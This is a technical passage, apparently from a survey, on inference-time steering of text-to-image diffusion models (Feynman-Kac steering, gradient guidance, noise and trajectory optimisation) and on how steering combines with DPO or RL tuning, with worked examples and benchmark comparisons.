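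The difference potential is exp(λ · (reward now − reward at the previous checkpoint)), which favours samples whose reward is rising. If the reward before the first checkpoint counts as zero, the differences add up to the final reward, as the condition requires. The max potential is exp(λ · highest reward so far), which favours samples that have scored well at any checkpoint. Its final weight divides out all the earlier ones.

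The example below uses invented rewards for four samples at one checkpoint, with λ = 10.

| Sample | Last reward | Reward now | Chance per draw, difference | Chance per draw, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 61% | 23% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 14% | 62% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 22% | 1% |
| D | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3% | 14% |

Sample A has gained 0.20, so its difference potential is e², or 7.4. The four potentials sum to 12.1, so A has a 61% chance of being picked in each of the four draws. A typical result is two copies of A, one each of B and C, and none of D. Under the max potential, B is the most likely to be drawn because it has the highest reward so far, and C almost certainly disappears.

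The two copies of A start out identical and diverge as the sampler adds different noise to each. A deterministic sampler, which flow-matching models normally use, would leave them identical. For that case, *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts with more samples and drops the poor ones without copying the rest.

Resampling also reduces variety, so many programs skip it when the weights are fairly even. The usual measure of evenness is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared chances. It equals k when all weights are the same and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. In the example it is about 2.3 for the difference potential, so a program that resamples only below k/2, here 2, would let all four samples continue. Singhal and colleagues state this rule the other way round, which is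 probably a slip.

In their tests, the max potential gave the best GenEval scores. Averaged over all four samples on SD 1.5, it reached 0.540, compared with 0.526 for the difference potential and 0.499 for a potential that adds up all rewards so far. A sample that reaches ImageReward's ceiling early can't improve any more, so the difference potential penalises it. However, the max potential left the samples more alike.

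A smaller λ preserves more variety between images and lowers the GenEval score only slightly. With the difference potential and λ = 10, the average distance between the CLIP features of the four SD 1.5 images fell from 0.31 to 0.10, and GenEval rose from 0.448 to 0.522. With λ = 2, the distance was 0.23 and GenEval was 0.511. Variety matters mainly to a user who wants several images to choose from.

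Feynman-Kac steering needs no gradients, only enough memory or time to generate k samples. Steering four samples on SD 1.5 took 8.1 seconds, 0.8 seconds more than generating four independent images, because of the extra scoring at the checkpoints. The reward doesn't alter the model's individual steps, so the method only produces images that the model could generate without steering.

Singhal and colleagues also argue that steering lets a small model outperform a larger one in less time. Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four steered samples beat unsteered SDXL on GenEval (0.629 against 0.557). It took 9.1 seconds on two GPUs working in parallel and 17.4 seconds on one, compared with 11.5 seconds for SDXL. SDXL still scored higher on HPSv2, which was not used for steering.

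### Why half-denoised images are hard to score

Steering at a checkpoint relies on the reward of x̂₀, which can be misleading. At a high noise level, many different pictures could still emerge from xₜ, and x̂₀ is roughly their average. If a dog could end up on the left or the right, the average shows a faint smear in both places. Reward models learn from finished images, which rarely look like this. Even a model that scored finished images perfectly would go wrong here, because the score of an average picture isn't the same as the average of the individual pictures' scores.

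Sharper previews help only partly. Yeh and colleagues ran a deterministic sampler to the end from each noisy image, scored the finished picture with the reward model, and compared that score with the average over many random completions. The typical error grew from 0.08 at a low noise level to 0.40 near pure noise with a 20-step sampler, and from 0.17 to 0.49 with a fast one-step model.

Another remedy is to train a scorer on noisy images. Singhal and colleagues steered an ImageNet model towards a requested class, using a classifier for both resampling and gradients. The finished images had an average probability of 0.59 of belonging to the class when the classifier was an ordinary one applied to x̂₀, and 0.88 when it was trained on noisy images. But this approach requires new training for every reward, which steering is supposed to avoid.

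The early steps settle the layout, so steering has most to gain there, and that is also where its reward is least reliable.

### Backtracking and mixing noise

Two gradient-free methods intervene more often than Feynman-Kac steering. The first, from Zhang and colleagues (2025), denoises a single sample and tracks the score of x̂₀. When the score falls below a threshold for that noise level, the method adds noise back and denoises again from there. Difficult prompts trigger more retries, so they get more computation. On SSD-1B, a compact version of SDXL, this matched best-of-N with as little as half the computation. Those tests used the benchmark's scorer as the reward, so they measure how efficiently the method raises that score, not whether the images are better by an independent standard.

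The second method, Demon, comes from Yeh and colleagues. Each denoising step normally adds one random noise sample. Demon instead draws K candidates and estimates the reward each would lead to. It adds the candidates together, with positive weights for those with above-average estimated reward and negative weights for those below average. It then rescales the sum to the length of ordinary noise and uses it for the step.

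Demon estimates a finished image K times per step, which makes it slow. With 16 candidates and 16 steps on SD 1.4, it took five minutes on an RTX 3090 GPU to reach an aesthetic score of 6.72. With a one-step model for the estimates, it ran 64 steps in the same time and scored 7.27, well above the best-of-N ceiling of 6.5. Each mixture looks like ordinary noise, so no single step is unusual, but a long run of favourable steps can reach images that random sampling would almost never produce.

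### Gradient guidance

A differentiable reward tells the sampler which small change to the noisy image would raise the score. Gradient guidance adds this information to the denoiser's prediction at each step:

ε̂_guided = ε̃ − √(1 − aₜ) · λ · ∇r(c, x̂₀)

Here ε̃ is the noise prediction after classifier-free guidance, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ. The sampler removes the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from the prediction moves the image towards a higher reward.

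To compute the gradient, the program has to work backwards from the score through the reward model, the image decoder and the denoiser. It must keep their intermediate results in memory, and it can't use a reward that isn't differentiable. Another version needs less computation because it takes the gradient with respect to x̂₀ and skips the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a general form that combines both versions.

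Singhal and colleagues compared gradient guidance with the gradient-free methods on SD 1.5, using ImageReward as the target.

| SD 1.5 | Seconds | ImageReward | GenEval | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.4 | 0.187 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| Best of four | 7.3 | 0.737 | 0.524 | 0.265 |
| Feynman-Kac, four samples | 8.1 | 0.898 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Gradient guidance, one sample | 20 | 0.668 | 0.45 | 0.245 |
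| Feynman-Kac with gradients, four samples | 55 | 1.290 | 0.56 | 0.268 |

Gradient guidance alone took more than twice as long as Feynman-Kac steering and did worse on every score. It raised ImageReward by 0.48 but barely changed the two held-out scores, GenEval and HPSv2, which suggests that much of the gain was reward exploitation. Adding gradients to Feynman-Kac steering raised ImageReward by another 0.39 but also barely changed the held-out scores. The advantage of Feynman-Kac steering over best-of-four is also less clear on these scores, since GenEval was slightly higher and HPSv2 was no higher.

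Gradient guidance is prone to exploiting the reward model because gradients can find changes that raise the reward but are too small or too strange for a person to value. For instance, an almost invisible change to the pixels can make an image classifier assign a class with very high confidence. Each gradient step can also move xₜ outside the range of inputs the denoiser was trained on.

One countermeasure is to add noise back after each push and denoise again at the same level, repeating this several times. Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that, with infinitely many small denoising steps, this is equivalent to a standard procedure for sampling from the tilted distribution. The extra rounds pull the image back towards realistic ones, but they require more denoiser calls.

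They also tried using one classifier for the gradient and another to choose among the finished samples. With eight samples per image on an ImageNet task, a third classifier recognised the requested class in 49% of images, compared with 36% when one classifier did both jobs. Evidently, the second classifier often gives low scores to samples that the first wrongly scores highly.

### Optimising the noise or the text embedding

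Gradient guidance makes one pass through the denoising steps and relies on the reward of x̂₀. Direct noise optimisation (DNO), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores the finished image instead. It generates an image, works backwards through the entire sampling run to find how each noise input affected the score, adjusts the starting noise and any noise added later, and generates the image again. This avoids scoring half-denoised images, but every update needs gradients through all the denoiser calls.

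DNO is therefore slow. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took 427 seconds per image on SD 1.5, even on an H100 GPU. The denoiser still makes every prediction, but the optimised noise may no longer resemble the random noise it was trained on, so the image can fall outside the range the model usually produces.

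Other methods change the text input instead of the noise. DATE adjusts the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. It scores x̂₀ at selected steps, so each gradient passes through only one denoiser call.

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, adjust the embedding of the empty prompt ∅, which classifier-free guidance uses for its prediction without the prompt. At each denoising step they look for a new embedding ∅′ that maximises

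λ₁ · r(c, x̂₀) − λ₂ · ( bₜ · ‖ε̃(∅′) − ε̃(∅)‖² + ‖∅′ − ∅‖² / 2σ² )

where bₜ depends on the noise level and σ sets how freely the embedding may move. The first penalty is the KL divergence between the new and the original denoising step. Tuning penalises the same quantity, except that here the weights stay fixed and only the embedding changes. The penalty is strongest at high noise levels, where the reward is unreliable, and the number of updates per step increases as the image becomes clearer. After the updates, the sampler draws three candidates for the next noisy image and keeps the one with the best predicted reward.

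On an L40S GPU, this method took 8 minutes 40 seconds to reach the HPSv2 score that DNO reached in 19 minutes 38 seconds, and it used 17.6 gigabytes of memory to DNO's 20.4. Kim and colleagues argue that the text embedding protects against exploitation of the reward, because changing it alters the meaning of a picture and can't easily produce meaningless pixel patterns.

The protection has limits. Another version of the method estimates the gradient from small random changes to the embedding, so it works with rewards that aren't differentiable. When this version was used to make JPEG files smaller, the average file shrank from 81 to 34 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89. DNO did even more damage on the same task.

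### Optimising the trajectory

Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO), the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, gets its gradients without working backwards through the denoiser at all. It treats the denoiser's predictions as numbers that it can change freely:

1. Generate an image in the usual way and store the starting noise and every predicted noise.
2. Score the finished image and compute how the score depends on each stored value, with gradients through the reward model, the decoder and the sampler's arithmetic only.
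3. Move all the stored values a small step towards a higher score.
4. Run the denoiser again along the changed path, and blend each stored prediction with the denoiser's new one.
5. Score the result, and repeat from step 2. After ten rounds, keep the best image.

The gradient in step 2 is simple because, in most samplers, the finished image is a weighted sum of the starting noise and the predictions, with weights fixed in advance. The gradient for each stored value is therefore the gradient for the finished image multiplied by a constant, and step 3 moves the image in the same direction as editing it directly would. DTO differs from direct editing in step 4, where the denoiser responds to the change.

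The blend in step 4 is

ε_new = ε′ + wₜ · (ε_stored − ε′)

where ε′ is the denoiser's own prediction. The weight wₜ starts near zero at the noisiest steps, rises to one half at the midpoint and is 1 for the rest of the run. The denoiser thus controls most of the early steps, while the late ones keep their optimised values in full.

The table shows what Zhang and colleagues measured for SD 1.5 on an H100 GPU.

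| SD 1.5 | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.3 | 5 |
| Best of ten, generated together | 6.3 | 20 |
| DATE | 16.6 | 12 |
| DTO | 16.7 | 11 |
| DNO | 427 | 18 |

DTO runs the whole sampler eleven times, which accounts for most of its running time. Zhang and colleagues describe it as about ten times faster than DNO, but by their timings it is about 26 times faster. DTO needs a differentiable reward.

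DTO does not force its stored predictions to match what the denoiser would predict, so it can easily produce images outside the model's range. Without blending, the stored predictions differed from the denoiser's by 43% of their size on average, and FID against COCO photographs rose from the base model's 135 to 236. With blending, the difference was 12% and FID was 131. The base model's FID is far above the roughly 20 that Wang and colleagues measured with 50,000 images, probably because this test used far fewer. Blending keeps the images realistic by this measure, but ordinary sampling would still not find them. DTO's average HPSv2 score was 40.8, while the best of 20 ordinary samples, which took about as long, averaged 28.1.

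## What theory predicts when steering is added to a tuned model

Steering can start from a tuned model as easily as from a base model. Ideal tuning on a reward r has already multiplied the base distribution by exp(r/β). Ideal steering with a reward s at strength λ multiplies the result by exp(λs), which gives

p(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp( r(c, x)/β + λ s(c, x) )

where ∝ means "equal up to a normaliser". The exponents add, and the order of the two stages makes no difference.

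### Two tilts make one larger tilt

If s equals r, the exponent is (1/β + λ) · r. Tuning alone with a smaller coefficient, β / (1 + λβ), would give the same distribution. For example, with β = 1 and λ = 1, the combination matches tuning with β = 0.5. Steering with the tuned model's own implicit reward is one case where s equals r. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) does this by mixing the outputs of the base and tuned denoisers.

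Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, use the same algebra in the other direction, splitting one large tilt into many small ones and training the model a little further for each. They tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, for which they could calculate the exact answer.

If s differs from r, the combination is the optimum for a weighted sum of the two rewards, r + λβ s, with β unchanged. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from a similar weighted sum to combine models tuned on separate rewards. For a real Diffusion-DPO model, the weights are unknown because the learning rate and the length of training also determine how large a tilt the model has learned.

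*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) calls guidance "orthogonal to fine-tuning methods" because it needs no retraining. Guidance can be added to a tuned model without training it again, but the gains from the two methods can overlap because both change the same exponent.

### The exponents add, but the mean rewards do not

Suppose a prompt has only three possible images, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The base model generates them with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the effect of repeatedly tilting these probabilities by exp(r).

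| Units of tilt | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 1.81 |

Ideal tuning with β = 1 could count as one unit, and steering the tuned model at λ = 1 could bring the total to two. Tuning alone raises the mean reward by 0.21, and so does steering alone. Together they raise it by 0.72, compared with a sum of 0.42. But the fourth unit adds less than the third, because by then most images already have the highest reward.

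The mean reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under the current distribution. If every image for a prompt had the same reward, no reweighting could raise the mean. In the example, the variance is 0.12 for the base model, 0.66 after two units and 0.20 after four.

When rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a tilt of strength λ raises the mean by λσ² and leaves the spread unchanged, so the gains from tuning and steering add exactly. Steering with s also raises the mean of a held-out score, at a rate equal to that score's covariance with s. If all the scores jointly follow a bell curve, these covariances stay fixed and the gains add on every score. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that the gains add fully, and departures from this should come from skewed rewards, ceilings or imperfect methods.

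Extremely strong steering would make tuning irrelevant if the base and tuned models could produce the same set of images. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes that, as the tilt grows, a tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward images the starting model can produce. Those images would then be the same for both models.

Win rates can also hide addition, because they flatten well below 100% even when the underlying rewards add. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N beats a single draw from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4. If tuning alone wins 70% of comparisons with the base model, it gains 20 percentage points over an even split, while best-of-4 gains up to 30. Adding the full gains would require a win rate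 of 100%.

### What steering needs from its starting model

No steering method samples exactly from the ideal tilted distribution in general. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) points out that doing so can be computationally intractable even for a simple quadratic reward. Practical methods approximate the distribution, and how well they do so depends on where they start.

Part of the difficulty is that steering acts on noisy images. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, derive the exact correction for a tilt by exp(r/β). It is the gradient of log E[exp(r(c, x₀)/β)], where E averages over the finished images that the model could still reach from xₜ. For tuning followed by steering, this quantity splits into two parts:

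log E_ref[exp(r/β + λs)] = log E_ref[exp(r/β)] + log E_tuned[exp(λs)]

Ideal tuning has already built the first part into the denoiser. Steering has to supply the second, which averages over the finished images the tuned model would produce. A guidance network trained on the base model's images would therefore be slightly wrong for the tuned model. Scoring the tuned denoiser's x̂₀ avoids that mismatch, but not the bias from scoring a half-denoised image. Following the reward's gradient adds another error. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) explains that this doesn't sample from the tilted distribution unless the sampler also reweights the samples.

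Best-of-N avoids these problems because it scores only finished images, but it can't move far from its starting model. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.40 for N = 10 and 3.62 for N = 100. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample to earlier papers that treated the formula as exact. With two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The bound is close to exact when every output is rare, as it is for images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof to continuous outputs, including those of diffusion models.

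The probability of any particular output also has a limit. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the density of best-of-N as

N · p(x|c) · C(x)ᴺ⁻¹

where C(x) is the share of the model's own outputs that x beats. C(x) is at most 1, so selection makes no image more than N times as likely as before. This is why rare images benefit from tuning first. In the three-image illustration, the chance of getting the best image in four tries is 4% from the base model and 22% after one unit of tuning.

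| Mean reward (illustration) | One image | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Tuned | 0.32 | 0.92 |

Full addition would give 0.59 for the steered tuned model, so here the combination gains much more than the sum.

Tuning has a similar benefit for methods that reweight or resample many images. If the target is two units of tilt, reweighting the base model's images gives an effective sample size of 13% of the number drawn. Starting from the model tuned by one unit raises this to 54%, so the same accuracy takes about a quarter as many samples. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) reports that reweighting in one go gives high-variance weights and causes mode collapse. It therefore uses small steps to tune models that generate sequences by filling in masked tokens.

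Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use coverage to describe how suitable a starting model is. They measure it as the share of the target's outputs that are at least M times as likely under the target as under the starting model. When this share is lower, best-of-N needs fewer samples. In the illustration with M = 5, the share is 26% for the base model and zero for the tuned one.

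They also prove that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate if N suits the quality of the reward model. Larger values of N lead to reward hacking. This result assumes that the reward model accurately ranks typical outputs of the starting model. Tuning changes which outputs are typical, so a reward model that works well on the base model's images may be less accurate on the tuned model's.

### When lost spread outweighs a better mean

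The gain from best-of-N also depends on how much the rewards vary between images for the same prompt. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the best of four images scores 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on average. Mroueh proves that no method can gain more than √(2 · KL) standard deviations, where KL measures how far the method moves the model, provided the rewards have no heavier tails than a bell curve. For a divergence of 0.64 nats, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations. A better algorithm therefore can't recover much of the gain lost when rewards vary little.

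As a second example, suppose the base model's rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that tuning raises the mean to 0.15 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.8.

| Images drawn (illustration) | Base model, expected best | Tuned model, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.16 |

The tuned model is better for one or two images and worse for three or more. With four images, tuning would need to raise the mean by at least 0.21 to make up for the lost spread.

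This may have happened in the SDXL experiment of Singhal and colleagues, where steering raised ImageReward by 0.43 for the base model but by only 0.34 for the tuned one. A spread about a fifth smaller would produce that difference. ImageReward's ceiling doesn't explain it well, because the tuned model started slightly further below the ceiling. Their table gives no spreads, so a smaller spread is only one possible explanation.

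Ideal tuning can widen or narrow the spread of scores. In the three-image example, tuning first widens the spread because good images start out rare, and making them more common makes the scores more varied. Once most images are near the top score, more tuning narrows the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread should stay the same. Real tuning may narrow it even in that case, since tuned models have tended to make images for the same prompt more alike.

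### Tuning as amortised steering

A developer can also train a model to reproduce the results of steering, which does the extra computation once, during training, instead of for every image. Researchers call this amortisation. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a general version, policy distillation, in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. The steered model is the teacher, and training moves a student model's denoising steps towards the teacher's. The developer can then steer the student and repeat the process.

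On this account, ordinary tuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), where the teacher is an ideally steered model. This tends to make the student concentrate on part of the teacher's range. The reverse divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), penalises the student for missing images that the teacher would generate. Two tuned models with the same mean reward could therefore differ in how much variety they leave for later steering.

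*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) applies the tilt to the starting noise. If a fast generator g turns noise z directly into an image, drawing z with probability proportional to p(z) · exp(r(g(z))) makes the frozen generator produce exactly the tilted distribution of images. A small network learns to shift ordinary noise towards this noise distribution. Changing the weights, the noise or the sampling procedure can thus target the same distribution of images, and using one leaves less improvement for the others.

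Further steering can still help after training has amortised steering into the model. Suppose training reproduces best-of-four perfectly. Drawing four images from the trained model and keeping the best is then equivalent to keeping the best of 16 from the original. If rewards follow a bell curve, the average gain is 1.77 standard deviations. Each stage alone would give 1.03, so the combined gain is about 86% of their sum, 2.06. It falls short of the sum even with perfect training because the reward of the best of four images varies less from draw to draw than the reward of a single image.

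In practice, tuning also leaves room for steering to improve the results. Uehara and colleagues argue that converting a reward into training data loses information, whereas steering uses the reward directly. They expect steering to help tuned models most when the reward is highly accurate. Steering is also an easier task than training, because it adjusts individual images rather than the network that produces all of them.

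Pachebat and colleagues describe another gap, which affects some methods based on control theory. If the finished image depends on the starting noise, tuning can improve the image made from each starting noise but can't make promising ones more likely to be drawn. The tuned model then misses the tilted distribution even if training succeeds completely. Best-of-N could make up for part of this because it selects among starting noises.

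*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) distinguishes distillation from training that anticipates how people will later use the model. Balashankar and colleagues developed a method of the second kind for language models. They prove that, for any later selection procedure, ordinary KL-penalised tuning on a suitably transformed reward gives the best model. For best-of-N, the transformation gives extra weight to the best outputs. They replace each output's reward with u, the share of the base model's outputs that the output beats, and then use e¹⁰ᵘ as the reward for best-of-four. An improvement from u = 0.9 to u = 1 then counts about 55 times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6.

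This raised the best-of-four win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the best existing method. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) also includes the later selection in its training objective. Diffusion-DPO's objective doesn't account for later steering, so the tuned model that produces the best single images may not be the best one to steer.

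### Predictions for a four-arm comparison

On prompts where the base model rarely succeeds, tuning and steering together should gain at least as much as the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a perfect checker selects from four images. If tuning raises the success rate of a single image from 5% to 10%, the rate after selection rises from 19% to 34%. On an easier prompt, tuning might raise the single-image rate from 60% to 70%, but the rate after selection would rise only from 97% to 99%, so tuning would add about two points instead of ten. An average over all prompts would mix these effects, but experimenters could separate them by grouping prompts by the base model's success rate.

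Overlap should also be large when steering and tuning use the same reward and the tuned model already scores near that reward's maximum. Drawing more images from the base model may then match steering the tuned model, but with more compute per final image. Varying the number of images drawn would show how many extra draws tuning replaces.

Different rewards should give better results on held-out scores than using the same one twice. Suppose each reward is the sum of true quality q and its own error, so that r = q + eᵣ and s = q + eₛ. The combined exponent is

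(1/β + λ) · q + eᵣ/β + λ eₛ

When tuning and steering use different rewards, both stages favour true quality, but each reward's error affects only one stage. If they use the same reward, its error grows as fast as the quality term. Mroueh shows how overestimation by an imperfect reward reduces the improvement in true reward. PickScore is probably a poor choice for steering most Diffusion-DPO models, because it shares their training data and so may share their errors. One could test this by steering the same tuned model with several rewards and comparing the results on one held-out score.

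Tuning should hurt the steered result in two situations. The first is when the tuning reward favours images that the steering reward scores poorly, for example when people voted for a style but the steering reward measures layout. The second is when tuning reduces the spread of rewards too much, so that the tuned model can lead when each model makes one image but fall behind as N grows. Experimenters can check for this in advance by generating a few dozen unsteered images per prompt from each model. These are enough to estimate the mean and spread of each model's rewards, and hence roughly the N at which the base model should overtake the tuned one.

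## Experiments that steer tuned models with a separate reward model

If tuning and steering use different rewards, their gains should roughly add on a held-out score, unless tuning has made the images too similar. Singhal and colleagues ran the four arms needed to check this. They sampled from the Diffusion-DPO models that Wallace and colleagues released for SD 1.5 and SDXL, and from the untuned originals, each with and without steering.

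### Feynman-Kac steering of Diffusion-DPO models

Each steered model generated four samples per prompt with λ = 10 and kept the one with the highest ImageReward, so the steered base and steered tuned models needed the same compute. The unsteered models generated one image per prompt. GenEval uses its own 553 prompts, while the ImageReward and HPSv2 scores come from the ImageReward benchmark's prompts.

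| | GenEval | HPSv2 | ImageReward (steered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, base | 0.448 | 0.245 | 0.187 |
| SD 1.5, tuned with DPO | 0.467 | 0.255 | 0.343 |
| SD 1.5, base, steered | 0.546 | 0.263 | 0.898 |
| SD 1.5, tuned, steered | 0.575 | 0.276 | 0.885 |
| SDXL, base | 0.557 | 0.289 | 0.871 |
| SDXL, tuned with DPO | 0.581 | 0.296 | 0.859 |
| SDXL, base, steered | 0.649 | 0.302 | 1.298 |
| SDXL, tuned, steered | 0.676 | 0.317 | 1.198 |

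Subtracting the base model's score from the others gives the gains.

| | Tuning alone | Steering alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, SD 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.127 |
| GenEval, SDXL | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| HPSv2, SD 1.5 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| HPSv2, SDXL | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| ImageReward, SD 1.5 | 0.156 | 0.711 | 0.867 | 0.698 |
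| ImageReward, SDXL | −0.012 | 0.427 | 0.415 | 0.327 |

On the two held-out scores, tuning and steering together improve both models by at least the sum of their separate gains. On ImageReward, the score used for steering, the steered tuned model does no better than the steered base model. Judged by ImageReward alone, tuning would seem to add nothing once the model is steered, but the held-out scores suggest that it still helps.

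The paper gives no error bars, but they can be estimated roughly. With one image for each of 553 prompts, a GenEval score near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 0.03, or somewhat less because both models get the same prompts. Tuning alone raises SDXL's score by only 0.024, which is too small for this test to show whether steering's gain adds fully to tuning's or not at all. Telling these apart would take roughly six steered images per prompt. The main evidence that the gains add is that the steered tuned model scores highest on both held-out measures with both base models, though these four comparisons are not independent experiments.

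The ImageReward shortfall is also uncertain, because the benchmark has 100 prompts. With that many, the standard error of an average score is about 0.1, as large as the shortfall on SDXL.

The paper's text and results table also give different GenEval scores for the tuned models with steering. The text gives 0.65 for SDXL and 0.56 for SD 1.5, while the table gives 0.676 and 0.575. If the text is right, the gains from tuning and steering would still add almost fully for SD 1.5, but tuning would add nothing to steering for SDXL, because the steered base model also scores 0.65. The table is probably more reliable because it reports four decimal places, but the SDXL result on GenEval depends on its being right. The HPSv2 figures have no such conflict.

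Steering raised ImageReward by 0.71 for the base SD 1.5 and by 0.54 for the tuned version, about a quarter less. The gains on other scores did not shrink. Steering added 0.098 to GenEval for the base model and 0.108 for the tuned one. A narrower spread of rewards after tuning, which might be the cause on SDXL, would normally reduce these gains too, so it is probably not the cause here. Perhaps a high ImageReward is a more reliable sign of a good picture among the tuned model's images, or the difference may be noise.

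The evidence comparing steering with tuning is much clearer than the evidence on combining them. Singhal and colleagues report that two steered samples from the base model are enough to beat the tuned model on GenEval. Plain best-of-four sampling from the base model also beats it, scoring 0.524 on SD 1.5 and 0.635 on SDXL. On HPSv2, best-of-four scores 0.265 against 0.255 for DPO-tuned SD 1.5, and ties with DPO-tuned SDXL at 0.296. On these scores, the released DPO models improve on their base models no more than best-of-four sampling does.

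They also tested a version of SD 1.4 that DDPO had tuned to match prompts better, using the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. The tuned model scored 0.437 on GenEval, slightly below the untuned model's 0.441, while steering the untuned model gave 0.549. They list no steered version of the DDPO model. They also list no best-of-four result for the DPO models, which would show whether resampling halfway through is still better than simple selection once a model has been tuned.

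### Random search on a tuned SDXL

Ma, Tong and colleagues applied random search, their name for best-of-N over starting noises, to SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO. On PickScore multiplied by 100, tuning raised the base model's score by 0.15, from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding search raised it by another 1.00, to 23.54.

Search raised the tuned model's score by 1.00, so it can still improve a model after tuning. The experiment does not show whether tuning contributed to the final score, because it did not include search on base SDXL. If search also added 1.00 to the base model, that model would reach 23.39 and tuning would keep its full 0.15 advantage. If search added 1.15 to the base model, tuning would contribute nothing to the final score.

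Gains of about this size are possible without tuning. In their tests of Direct Trajectory Optimization, Zhang and colleagues also generated ten images per prompt with base SDXL and kept the one HPSv2 scored highest. This raised PickScore from 22.58 to 23.10, and selecting by PickScore should raise it further. The prompts differ, so these numbers can't replace the missing arm, but they make it plausible that search accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

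The other weakness is that the scores used for selection were also the ones reported, so a rise in PickScore was almost guaranteed. Even without this problem, PickScore would be a poor measure because it shares training data with the tuned model.

### Selection before and after reinforcement learning

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning with Flow-GRPO on a GenEval reward. Flow-GRPO is a different method from DPO, but this test is more informative because Flow-GRPO's gain is far larger, which makes it much easier to see what selection adds.

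They generated 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, none of which had appeared in training, and used the same 32 starting noises for both models. An image counted as correct only if it met every part of the prompt, with exactly the requested number of objects. This is stricter than the official rule. They then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

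pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. For a prompt with 5 correct images out of 32, pass@4 is 51%. This is the success rate of best-of-four with a selector that never makes a mistake by the benchmark's own rule.

Pass@1 and pass@32 for each of the two models give a four-arm comparison. The last column shows how many images from the base model a perfect selector needs to match a single image from the tuned model.

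| | Base, 1 image | Tuned, 1 image | Base, best of 32 | Tuned, best of 32 | Base images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
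| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 31 |

Tuning and selection each raise the overall score by about 0.4, but adding both gains to the base score would exceed the maximum of 1. The failure rate is easier to interpret. It is 49% for the base model, 9% with tuning alone and 8% with selection alone. If each method removed the same share of failures with or without the other, using both would leave about 1.5%. The actual figure is about 1%, so the two methods combine well by this measure.

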